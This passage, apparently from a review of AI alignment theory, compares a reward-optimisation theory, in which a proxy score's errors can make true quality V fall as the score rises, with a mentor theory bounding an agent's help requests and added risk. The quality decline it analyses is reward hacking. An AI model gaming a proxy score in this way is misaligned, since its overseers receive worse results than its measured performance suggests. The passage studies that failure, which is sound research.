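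Small changes to the assumptions do limited damage to both theories. The reward theory's reassuring result for light-tailed errors does not require the errors to be exactly independent of quality, V. If V and the errors are normal with variances of 1 and 4, average V rises with the score as long as their correlation is above −0.5, and falls if it is below. In the mentor theory, doubling how sharply risk can change between similar situations only doubles the bound on added risk, but a sudden jump in risk violates the assumption that this rate of change is limited.

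The hardest test of a theoretical model is whether it predicts new phenomena that experiments can verify. Saberi and Ilyas emphasise this test in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, slides for a group that studies the foundations of machine learning. The reward theory partly passes. It implies that stretching the scale of the scores can ruin training even if their ranking stays the same, and Zhang and colleagues observed this. But tail weight alone did not predict the decline in V that Gao and colleagues found.

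The mentor theory gives a testable upper limit on the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question. If one measurement describes each situation, making a run 10,000 times as long should reduce the limit to about a tenth of its original value. With ten measurements, the limit should fall by only about a third. An agent that asks less often than the limit is consistent with the theory, but one that asks far more often would show that some assumption had failed.

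The last question identifies models that predict disaster under all conditions, such as the model that treats the Moon as a point, so that even the fastest rocket misses. Both theories do well on this question because each gives conditions under which things should go well. In the reward theory, errors must be light-tailed and independent. In the mentor theory, the mentor's choices must follow a learnable pattern and carry over to similar situations. A developer who cannot confirm these conditions at least knows what to investigate before relying on the system.
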